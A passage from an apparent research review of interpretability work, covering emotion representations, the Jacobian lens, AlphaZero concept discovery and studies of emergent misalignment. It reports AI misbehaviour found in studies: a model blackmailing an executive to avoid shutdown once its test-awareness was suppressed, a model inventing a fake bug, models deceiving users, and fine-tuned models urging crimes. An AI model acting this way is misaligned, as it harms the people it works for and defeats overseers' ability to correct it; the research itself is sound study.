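Emotions have become a common test case for this kind of search. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report that its model Claude contains 171 emotion concepts, such as curiosity and desperation, and that these influence what the model writes. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports similar representations in two open models, although the models formed them at different depths. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) identifies a small set of emotional dimensions that carried over to eight datasets in five languages.

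These studies provide good evidence that language models represent emotion concepts consistently, but they do not show that models have emotions. Goldenberg and Gross add that neuroscientists do not find consistent, separate representations in people, whose brain activity during an emotion varies a good deal from one occasion to another. A model may have learned how people write about anger without reproducing what happens in an angry person.

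*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (July 2026) questions whether finding an emotion direction explains anything (an *explanans* is whatever does the explaining). Suppose researchers attribute a model's angry reply to its "anger" direction. They found that direction by looking for whatever accompanies angry text, so the explanation is close to circular. They could use more general dimensions, such as valence, but the choice seems arbitrary, and each dimension needs its own explanation.

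The paper proposes to explain emotions with the semantic primes of the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, such as "want", "bad" and "because". In a rough paraphrase, someone who is angry thinks that another person did something bad and wants to do something because of it. If the theory is right, no simpler meanings lie behind the primes, so the explanation can stop there. The researchers studied four models: Llama-1B, Gemma-2B, Gemma-9B and OLMo-7B. They report three main results:

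- They could recover the primes from the models' internal activity.
- In one of the models, which they used as a reference, steering with a direction built from primes controlled emotion about three times as strongly as the best direction built from *appraisals*, and about twice as selectively.
- The model treated a paraphrase in primes as interchangeable with the emotion it described.

Appraisals are a person's judgements about an event, such as how pleasant it is or who is responsible for it. They are a serious rival because many psychologists think emotions depend on them, and because *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) had already used probes and interventions to study them in language models.

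Recovering the primes is the least surprising of these results. "Good", "want" and "know" are very common words, so representing them would be useful to a language model whether or not other languages have equivalents. The interchangeable paraphrases could simply show that the model recognizes paraphrases. Language models can become quite good at paraphrasing in primes. The two that Baartmans and colleagues trained to do this outperformed GPT-4o.

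The steering result is stronger evidence, because it compares the primes with a rival explanation and measures an effect on what the model does. But a ratio of three to one does not show how often the steering worked, since the success rates could be 90% and 30% or 3% and 1%. The comparison also comes from a single model. To attribute the effect to the primes themselves, researchers would need to show that primes also work better than equally common words that are not primes, such as "house" or "money".

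Using the primes may be circular too. A direction built from "someone did something bad to me" probably overlaps with one built from angry text, because the phrase describes a situation that makes people angry. Researchers could check this as in the sycophancy study, by removing the part of the first direction that overlaps with the "anger" direction and testing whether what remains still controls the emotion.

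The study is encouraging but indirect evidence for Wentworth and Lorell's argument. It suggests that a list of concepts from the study of word meanings can lead to better interventions than a list from psychology. However, the theory of semantic primes specifies which words to look for, but not what pattern of activity they should produce. It is also disputed whether the list is universal, and *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes the claim that every language expresses certain meanings as a proposal by several linguists.

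An engineer can avoid the search by designing a system that uses primes from the start. *Faithful by Definition* (Xing and Cambria, 2026) describes a classifier that first paraphrases a text in primes and then classifies the emotion from that paraphrase. The paraphrase serves as an explanation and is also part of how the system reaches its answer. This design may be useful in practice, but it is not evidence that other networks use the primes.

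### Reading activity as words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took the more direct approach of labelling a language model's activity with words. They worked at Anthropic and mainly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates which words a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later:

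1. Calculate how a very small change to the activity *h* in one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same point in the text and at every later point.
2. Average these effects over many points in 1,000 different texts. The result is a table of numbers, *J*, for that layer.
3. To read a new pattern of activity, multiply it by *J* and rescale the result. Then apply *W*, the table that the model itself uses to convert its final activity into scores for the next word:

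word scores = *W* × rescaled(*J* × *h*)

The highest-scoring *tokens*, which can be whole words or parts of words, form a short list. Averaging matters because activity may lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. The average shows what the activity tends to make the model produce in general.

An older method, the *logit lens*, applies *W* directly to the activity in earlier layers, as if every layer used the same format. Gurnee and colleagues found it also useful, but less reliable in earlier layers. Another method, the *tuned lens*, learns to predict the model's output from each layer, and it often showed the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

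In one test, the model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity along the "spider" direction with activity along the "ant" direction, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 similar questions, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

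The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers also replaced the directions for the answers. Replacing the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than replacing the answer, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

A concept should also be useful for more than one question. The researchers replaced the model's "France" direction with its "China" direction while it answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and it gave the right answers for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly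 present in the lens. Despite these failures, this is good evidence that some word-like directions work as reusable concepts.

### How much of the model the words cover

Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the activity they can build from a few of these word directions. About 25 directions were typically active at any one point, and together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Their share of the model's processing could be larger, because a small part of the activity can have a large effect.

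To measure that effect, the researchers obtained representations of concepts without using the lens, split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and made replacements with each part separately. In one experiment, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it had to answer a question with an unspoken intermediate step.

| Measure | Naming something | Two-step question |
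|---|---|---|
| Share of variation inside the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success with the word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Success with the part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the remainder | 5% | 28% |

Naming counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, while the two-step questions required the expected new answer to come first. The remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers kept it from affecting the J-space, so most of its effect also came through the word directions.

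These results support the idea that word meanings are a good guide to what a language model reasons with, and they show that researchers can make progress without a mathematical theory of those meanings. But language models learn from text and answer in words, and the lens finds directions by their effect on words. The teacup network learned only from video and has no vocabulary for the lens to use, so a theory of what to look for would be much more valuable there.

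The lens has other limits. It only has directions for single tokens, although the researchers describe ways to extend it to phrases, and its output is mostly meaningless in the first third of the model. A word in the output also doesn't always mean that the model is representing that particular thing. After the model read a list that contained only "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After the model read eight animals, the lens showed many that it had not yet read. The model seemed to represent the category "animal" through the words for its members.

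A word shown by the lens can be correct but ambiguous. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model said the situation was a test 3% of the time, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. Here "fake" apparently referred to the situation. In another case, the lens showed "fake" while the newer Opus 4.6 was deciding to invent a software bug and present it as real. There the word referred to the model's own deception, and only the context distinguished the two meanings.

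The models could sometimes report these representations. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that a thought might have been implanted and added the direction for a word such as "lightning", it named the concept in most trials. By contrast, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* found that language models did not report injected pain. This result doesn't show that those models lack a concept of pain, because the two studies used different models, and the word directions came from a method designed to find what a model is ready to say.

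Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a *global workspace*, which in one theory of consciousness makes selected information available to many parts of the brain. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) comments on the study after several rounds of discussion with one of its researchers, and the Anthropic report changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, includes a small reproduction on an open model and concludes that the findings neither prove nor disprove subjective experience. None of this work tests whether the model's concepts have the same boundaries as ours. A "spider" direction that people can name and use to change an answer might still include harvestmen, which have eight legs but are not spiders.

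Finally, a model can use information that the lens does not show. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer about the language and its choice of a famous author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When it continued passages whose lines were all roughly the same length, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but the lens showed numbers only when the researchers asked how long a line was. Someone relying on the lens while the model was writing would have wrongly concluded that it was not tracking line length.

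## Concepts in a network that have no human word

Researchers who look only for familiar concepts in a network can explain most of what it does and still miss something important. Suppose they find that a chess program tracks king safety, control of the centre and the value of each side's pieces. These concepts might explain most of its moves but not the one where it gives up its queen for no obvious reason. In an AI system with more power over people's lives, the unexplained part could be harmless, or it could determine the system's most important decisions.

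### Gibberish in the middle of an argument

A commenter on *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* made this objection by imagining Alice trying to understand Bob. If a key step in Bob's reasoning looks like gibberish to Alice, she should conclude that she has failed to understand him, not ignore the step. The commenter worried that Wentworth and Lorell's proposal would encourage researchers to ignore such steps, because the proposal covers only mental content that two minds can match.

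To prevent this, the commenter says a full translation should be enough to reproduce all of a network's capabilities. For a chess program, a strong player with unlimited time and only the translation would have to be able to play as well as the program. If the translation left out an important step, the player would sometimes choose worse moves. The translation also has to be in terms the player understands, because otherwise a copy of the program's code would meet the standard.

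Nobody could confirm that a translation fully meets this standard, because a system might use some abilities only in rare circumstances that no test covers. The standard is therefore more useful for defining success than for proving it.

Wentworth first replied that the passage in question was about two humans and applied to AI less directly. When the commenter pressed him, he agreed that AI systems might well use many concepts that are hard to translate, and that these would then be the hardest part of the problem. He gave two reasons for studying human concepts anyway:

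- **AI systems may use few untranslatable concepts**, or fewer as they become more capable. In that case, the main obstacle would be our poor understanding of human concepts.
- **Human concepts should come first even if AI systems use many others.** He expected alien concepts to be much easier to understand for someone who already understood human ones.

The first reply is a prediction about AI systems. Researchers could test it on systems that learned without human data by measuring how much of their performance depends on activity that people can interpret. If this share were large, and grew as the systems became more capable, Wentworth would probably be right. Language models are less suitable because they learned from human writing.

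The second reply is about the best order for research. It would gain support if methods developed for familiar concepts also worked on unfamiliar ones, and lose support if researchers made faster progress by starting with whatever a network uses, without a theory of human concepts.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, provides some evidence on both. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the program's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. This favours the first reply. But chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules, and finding many familiar concepts in a network does not show how many unfamiliar ones it has.

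### Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts unfamiliar to humans. They assumed, as probing does, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. They had no labelled examples of such concepts, so they used the continuations that AlphaZero explores before it moves, comparing the one it chose with worse ones.

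Let *z⁺ₜ* be the activity of one layer after *t* moves of the chosen continuation, and *z⁻ₜ* the activity after *t* moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for weights *v* that gave the chosen continuation a higher score at every step:

*v · z⁺ₜ* > *v · z⁻ₜ*

Among the weights that met this condition, they preferred those with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of the weights at zero. Suppose, for example, that a layer has three units and the activity is as follows:

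| Step | Chosen continuation | Worse continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 3, 4) |
| 2 | (1, 6, 3) | (4, 4, 2) |

The second unit is higher in the chosen continuation both times, so the weights (0, 1, 0) meet the condition. Neither the first nor the third unit meets it alone. The researchers also reversed the condition to find things that AlphaZero avoided.

This procedure produces many candidates, including familiar concepts and patterns that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways:

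1. **Late learning.** They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength preferred different moves. Concepts from these positions were more likely to be ones that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. **Teachability.** They looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others.
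3. **Novelty.** They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main directions of activity from each set. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games, however many directions they used.

The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 in every 1,000 passed both. Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar or meaningless rather than beyond human understanding. But if AlphaZero has concepts that are very hard to teach, this method would tend to discard them.

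The method partly supports Wentworth's second reply. The researchers checked that the method could recover known chess concepts before using it to find new ones, but they didn't need a theory of what human concepts are.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player studied three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. The players first solved puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles without any description of the concepts, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

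| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because the published counts imply at least about 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than reported. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

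A more serious problem is that, after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the players may simply have looked harder for surprising moves rather than learned the individual concepts. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility but think it is less likely with players who already look for such moves routinely. They could have tested it by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

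The researchers did run this comparison with the AI students. Students trained on examples of a concept learned it faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But the first group also improved more on random positions, so the examples must have taught them something about chess in general, and could have done the same for the grandmasters.

One puzzle shows what a new concept might look like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king more exposed. White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth much less, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been losing.

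In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero repositioned its queen to prepare to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. One grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". This player solved none of four puzzles for the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues admit it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They suggest the concept involves using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for longer-term and defensive purposes. That description fits much of strong chess, so a player could hardly learn the concept from it alone. They also found that the concept was connected to a familiar one, the amount of space White controls.

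Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero may differ mainly in which ideas they consider relevant in a given position. If so, AlphaZero's concepts may be new combinations of familiar ones, which would make them much less alien than the term "machine-unique knowledge" implies.

### New words for a model's concepts

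If people and AI systems have different concepts, researchers who label a network's activity with familiar words may hide the differences. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of the "sentiment neuron", researchers' name for a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

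They also want people to be able to use the new words in sentences. In principle, we could describe any concept in existing words, but the description might be too long to use. It would be hard to discuss a houseboat, for instance, if we had to explain what a house was every time. A useful new word also needs to be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to be informative.

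Hewitt and colleagues showed how to add such a word to a language model, which represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. They gave a new word its own list and used the word in instructions, each paired with a preferred response and a rejected one. They then adjusted only the new word's numbers until the model favoured the preferred responses. Because the rest of the model stayed the same, it behaved exactly as before on instructions without the new word.

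They tried this with Google's Gemma model in three small experiments:

- **Length.** When they asked for a response of 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, the original model never produced one of the right length. With a new word in place of "ensure", it did so much more often.
- **Variety.** They asked the model to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten truly random guesses would have a 69% chance. A new word for variety made the model's guesses much more varied and greatly raised its chance of success.
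- **Quality.** They had Gemma score several of its own responses to each instruction, then trained a new word to favour those it scored highest. When they asked for "extremely good" responses using the new word, Gemma gave the results an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones.

The first two experiments taught human concepts to a model, so only the third bears on concepts that people lack. That third experiment revealed something about Gemma's standards. Gemma gave an enthusiastic, detailed response when the researchers asked for a "good" tiramisu recipe, but refused to provide a recipe when they asked for one that was "not good". Refusals were often among the responses it scored lowest.

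But a gap of 0.6 points is modest, and the ordinary word "good" might have produced a similar one. The experiment also shows that people can use a word for a model's concept before they understand it, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that having the word does not guarantee understanding. They judge a new word by whether it helps people and models communicate. For example, if a model's idea of a good answer matched ours except that it favoured long answers, people could ask for a "good" but short one.

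Hewitt and colleagues also do not expect larger models to come to share our concepts without any new words, partly because people cannot explain why meaningless changes to an instruction sometimes transform a model's response. They add that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between our concepts and the models', since by definition these systems can do things people don't yet know how to do.

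This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because a system can outperform people without having any concepts they lack. Schut and colleagues note that superhuman ability may come from greater computing power or from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. When the Go program AlphaGo played its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, its move 37 astonished commentators. The program may have had a concept that no human player had, or it may have found the move by examining more possibilities than a person could.

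### Measuring what is left over

The disagreement between Wentworth and the commenter would be easier to settle if researchers could say how much of a network their explanations leave out. One measure compares the network's activity *h* with the activity *ĥ* that they can rebuild from the concepts they have found:

unexplained share = Σ ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / Σ ‖*h* − average *h*‖²

The word directions that the Jacobian lens found in Claude left at least 90% of the model's activity unexplained. The unexplained activity had much less effect on the model's answers than the explained part, and some of it may have concerned routine work such as grammar, so the figure does not mean that 90% of the model's reasoning used concepts that have no human word.

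A second measure, closer to the commenter's standard, is how much worse the network performs when researchers replace its activity with the rebuilt version. This shows whether the missing part matters for the task, but an average can hide rare failures. Suppose a chess program chooses the same move after the replacement in 995 of 1,000 positions. The other five could be the ones where it uses a concept nobody knows, even though the explanation seems almost complete.

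Neither measure shows whether people understand the part that researchers can rebuild. A sparse autoencoder might reproduce nearly all of a network's activity from features that nobody can interpret, or that have misleading names. Researchers would also need to report how much of the network's performance remains when they keep only the features whose effects people can predict.

Schut and colleagues decided where to look for new concepts by counting the independent directions that AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games each produced in AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and grandmasters' games 7,857, about 5% fewer. In another, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. These counts suggest that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games do not, but they are only a rough guide to the number of new concepts, because a concept may involve several directions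 and grandmasters may understand ideas that seldom arise in their games.

### Learnable, describable and out of reach

Whether a missing concept is a serious problem for interpretability depends on how much people can learn about it. There are roughly three possibilities:

- **People lack the concept but can learn it.** They can then use it themselves and recognise it in new cases. The AlphaZero study is the best evidence for this, although it involved only four exceptional players and may partly have measured a general improvement.
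- **People can describe the concept only roughly.** They might know what usually activates it and how it affects the network, but make mistakes in unusual cases. The new word for Gemma's standard of quality is probably an example, at least so far.
- **People cannot grasp the concept at all.** It might, for instance, depend on thousands of small details that no one could keep in mind together. Neither study tests this possibility.

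A concept can be learnable from examples and still hard to describe. The grandmaster who improved from none to two correct answers may have learned to recognise the bishop and queen manoeuvres this way, although the researchers could not define what the manoeuvres had in common. An interpreter who relied on written explanations would have missed the concept. However, someone who learns from examples can get most cases right while using a slightly different concept from the network's.

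Showing that people cannot learn a concept would be hard. The grandmasters got worse on two of AlphaZero's concepts, but they solved only about four puzzles before the teaching and four after, so bad luck or harder puzzles could easily explain the drop. Better teaching might also have helped. Stronger evidence would be that people kept failing after many examples and several methods of teaching, while another AI system learned the concept from the same examples.

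Researchers can still tell that such a concept matters. If removing some activity changes a network's decisions in ways no one can predict, they know their explanation is incomplete and roughly where the gap is.

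## Whether moral concepts are convergent

Moral concepts such as "harm", "consent" and "good" are the ones alignment researchers would most like AI systems to share with humans, and they are also among the hardest to derive from physics. Two systems that predict a gas well can both work out its temperature, but nobody has a similar argument that two systems that predict what happens in a town would both work out which of its laws are just.

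A system could share our morality to different degrees. Suppose Bob borrows money from Alice, promises to repay it, and doesn't. An AI system that reads about this might have any of the following:

- **The inputs to human values.** It understands that Alice and Bob are people, that Bob made a promise, and that breaking it hurt Alice.
- **The concept "good".** It groups Bob's behaviour with other things that people consider wrong, such as theft, and applies the distinction to new cases much as people do.
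- **Motivation.** It keeps its own promises because breaking them would be wrong.

A successful fraudster understands promises, and knows that breaking them is wrong, but breaks them anyway.

### Values and their inputs

Wentworth later clarified in a comment that his 70% estimate for a simple representation of human values was the probability that both the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. By then he had raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures, so the higher estimate is little evidence that "good" is one.

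AISafety.info makes a similar distinction. It considers a specific moral outlook, such as the virtue ethics of ancient Athens, unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but finds it plausible that some parts of human values and some of their inputs are natural abstractions. Shared inputs would at least narrow the search for human values, because a learner that knows our values concern people and promises can ignore the many possible values about arrangements of particles.

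Some inputs to moral concepts are probably more widely shared than others. Representing pain is useful to any learner that has to predict how animals behave, because an injured animal moves and eats differently. The concept of a promise is probably less widely shared, because promises exist only among creatures that communicate and rely on one another.

Two minds could share all their inputs and still differ on moral questions. For example, two people can agree on every fact about a lie that spared someone's feelings and disagree about whether it was wrong. Both would say they want the world to be good, but that isn't much of an agreement if they have different outcomes in mind.

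### Where "good" might come from

A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argued that the concept of "good" comes from the social life of primates. Evolutionary psychologists have traced human moral instincts to the problems of living in large groups whose members are mostly unrelated. If this is right, all human cultures should have much the same concept of good, but intelligent insects that lived in colonies of close relatives might not share it.

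Another commenter replied that instincts determine what motivates people, while concepts determine how they categorise the world. For example, people are neither completely selfish nor completely selfless, but they have concepts of both. This is a fair objection to equating the two, but instincts could still influence which categories are worth forming. Creatures that never felt cheated might have little use for the concept "unfair".

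Wentworth suggests that an alien might form our value-laden concepts to predict us. This applies to "good" too, since people often act on what they consider right or wrong. One reader of the post guessed that different kinds of agent would not reliably share the concept "good", but thought it might be natural for a system trying to predict people.

This is probably the best reason to expect language models to have moral concepts, since they learn by predicting what people write. But for prediction, they need a concept of what particular people call good. A model has to predict what both a medieval bishop and a modern atheist would write, so it needs to represent where they agree and disagree, but not which of them is right.

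Evidence from languages supports a shared concept of good and bad in general more than a specifically moral one. The semantic primes include "good" and "bad", but people also speak of good knives and bad weather. More specific moral words may be less stable, as "mercy" was in the Bible translations. A better test, like the one with colour chips, would give people from unconnected cultures the same descriptions of actions and compare which ones they call wrong.

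### The argument about Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3 is a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, models like it have led some people to believe that training can find a fairly general, and possibly natural, concept of good. The post's author sets out what would follow in each case:

- **If the concept is natural**, it is safer to hand important decisions over to AI systems. Refusing to do so could even be a risk, because people might retrain the systems to serve narrower goals.
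- **If the concept is convergent only within a narrow range of learners and training methods**, the model may be genuinely good in ordinary situations and still be unsafe to rely on. Its concept could agree with ours in most respects, and strong optimisation could exploit the remaining differences, as it does with image networks' concept of an apple.

Suppose a model judges 999,000 out of a million plans as people would. A plan picked at random will rarely be one of the 1,000 it misjudges, but the plan with the highest score could be one every time if the model's worst mistakes are to rate terrible plans as excellent. The author is therefore wary of giving such models much more reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns a high score, and of letting them work out their own values through long reflection. The author does not claim to know which of the two cases is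 true.

Whether moral concepts are natural or contingent may matter less than this suggests. "Apple" is a much better candidate for a natural concept than "good", yet image networks' versions of it still fail when someone searches hard for inputs that break them. A network can learn a natural concept poorly, and it could learn a contingent one accurately if it had enough of the right data. Anyone deciding whether to rely on Opus 3 needs to know how closely its concept of "good" matches ours in extreme cases, and good behaviour in ordinary conversations is consistent with either a close match or a poor one.

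The AI safety researcher davidad takes the optimistic side in *Dialogue*, a 2026 conversation about whether there is a natural abstraction of good. He thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models went from imitating human values to grasping such an abstraction. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* describes him as believing that some models are already close enough to good that their further reflection would probably benefit everyone.

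Davidad's opponent in the dialogue replied that neither people nor language models have found a natural abstraction of good, because if they had, we should be able to settle questions about abortion, eugenics and extreme concentrations of power. Davidad compared ethics to integration in mathematics, where the basic concept is simple but problems require many tricks, and some have no neat solution. The opponent answered that mathematicians at least agree on a definition and have solved whole classes of problems.

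The opponent's standard seems too strict as a test of convergence, since two learners can share a concept that neither has mastered. But davidad's evidence is also weak. His confidence grew largely through conversations with language models, and he accepts that these models adapt to whoever is talking to them. He also concedes that they often try to deceive users. He attributes the deception partly to reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and thinks a model can understand what is good without reliably acting on it.

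### When one bad lesson spreads

Davidad also cited *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they *fine-tuned* (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model went on to recommend crimes and praise dictators in conversations that weren't about programming.

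*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original team judged 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions misaligned, and 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. The misalignment largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself.

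Training a model on insecure code can make it more likely to give violent advice. There would be no obvious reason for this if the model stored the two as unrelated facts. Something in the model seems to connect them, and a general concept of bad behaviour is one candidate.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. Wrong advice in any of these areas also made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. After learning to give bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers caused misalignment too. A reward contains far less information than thousands of example answers, so the researchers suspected that training drew on something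 the model already represented.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. They narrowed these down to ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models.

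After training on just 200 harmless examples, the model that had learned from insecure code no longer gave misaligned answers. Both rounds of training probably changed which kind of behaviour the model favoured, rather than removing its concept of bad behaviour. If so, finding a concept of good in a model is little evidence that the model will remain good.

### A connection that was already there

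Nadaf looked for the connection in Qwen2.5-14B before it had any bad training. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, attributed once to a dangerously reckless speaker and once to a careful one. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description of the speaker. These differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, with an overlap of 0.513 on a scale where random directions would score about 0.0008.

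Nadaf then removed this pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the original model, without any fine-tuning, caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned.

This is good evidence that the model already represented something that links bad behaviour in different areas. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, which may be why the bad behaviour didn't spread. The result comes from a single model, and the contrast was between reckless and careful speakers. Recklessness is only part of what people mean by "bad", since someone can plan a murder carefully.

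Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models. It usually appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and they regard it as an avoidable result of training for too long. But a model that needs extra training to show the effect could still have had the underlying connection from the start.

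### One concept of bad behaviour or several

If a model had a single general concept of bad behaviour, different kinds of bad training should push its activity in the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this by fine-tuning copies of the same model on different data and extracting a "misalignment direction" from each copy. They compared the directions by their cosine:

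| Model | First training data | Second training data | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Bad medical advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

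Bad medical and financial advice had similar effects, but insecure code had a very different effect. Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model that had learned bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

The format of the training data seems to matter as much as how harmful it is. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average. The "unpopular tastes" are even harder to reconcile with a concept of moral badness. They included a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which is odd but not immoral. Yet the direction for bad medical advice was closer to the direction for these tastes than to the direction for the same advice written as code. The directions may have in common something closer to "an answer most people would dislike".

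Li and colleagues propose that the effects of bad training simply spread to prompts similar to the training data. They measured how close the original model's activity on 822 prompts was to its activity on the training data, then scored how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. Closer prompts received more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

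Open-endedness may explain part of the correlation, because for three of the four sets of training data, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended. The correlation also doesn't rule out a general concept. A model could have one and apply it more strongly in situations that resemble its training, much as a person who learned to cheat at cards might cheat at other games before cheating on their taxes.

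Measuring different kinds of bad behaviour separately gives a clearer test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and toxic language. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the possible increase had occurred:

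shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 50% to 70%, for example, gives a shift of 0.4. For Gemma 4 31B, the average shift was 0.43 for deception and no more than 0.07 for any other behaviour. The deception shift is larger than the rise in percentage points because the models already gave deceptive answers quite often before fine-tuning. Still, the model clearly became more deceptive without becoming much worse in other ways.

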